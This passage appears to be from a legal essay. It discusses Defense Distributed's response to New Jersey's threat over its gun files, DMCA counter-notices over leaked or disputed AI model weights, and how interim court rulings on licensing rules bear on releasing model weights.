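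Defense Distributed also gave way before any court had ruled on New Jersey's demands. In July 2018 the state's attorney general threatened to sue if it did not stop publishing gun files for people there, and the group took the files off its website within days. But it spent the next few months mailing them to customers on memory cards and USB drives. It put the files back online in 2020, but it uses a screening system to exclude people in New Jersey without a federal firearms license and everyone outside the United States, evidently because of the continuing threat of prosecution.

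A user who thinks weights can't be copyrighted could honestly send GitHub a counter-notice saying that a takedown was a mistake. Few people holding leaked weights would send one, because they would have to identify themselves and could face a trade secret claim. A company that had lawfully downloaded an open-weight model and was fighting over the license would have less to fear. If it sent a counter-notice, the developer would have to sue to keep the files down, and prove that it owned a copyright in the weights. A developer might let one page return to GitHub rather than risk a ruling that would weaken all its licenses.

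The uncertainty about speech rights matters most just before a release. If a judge suspended a licensing rule for even a day, the developer could publish the weights, and no later ruling could undo that. If the judge left the rule in force during the lawsuit, the government might delay the release by months even if it eventually lost. By then, another developer might have published an equally good model.
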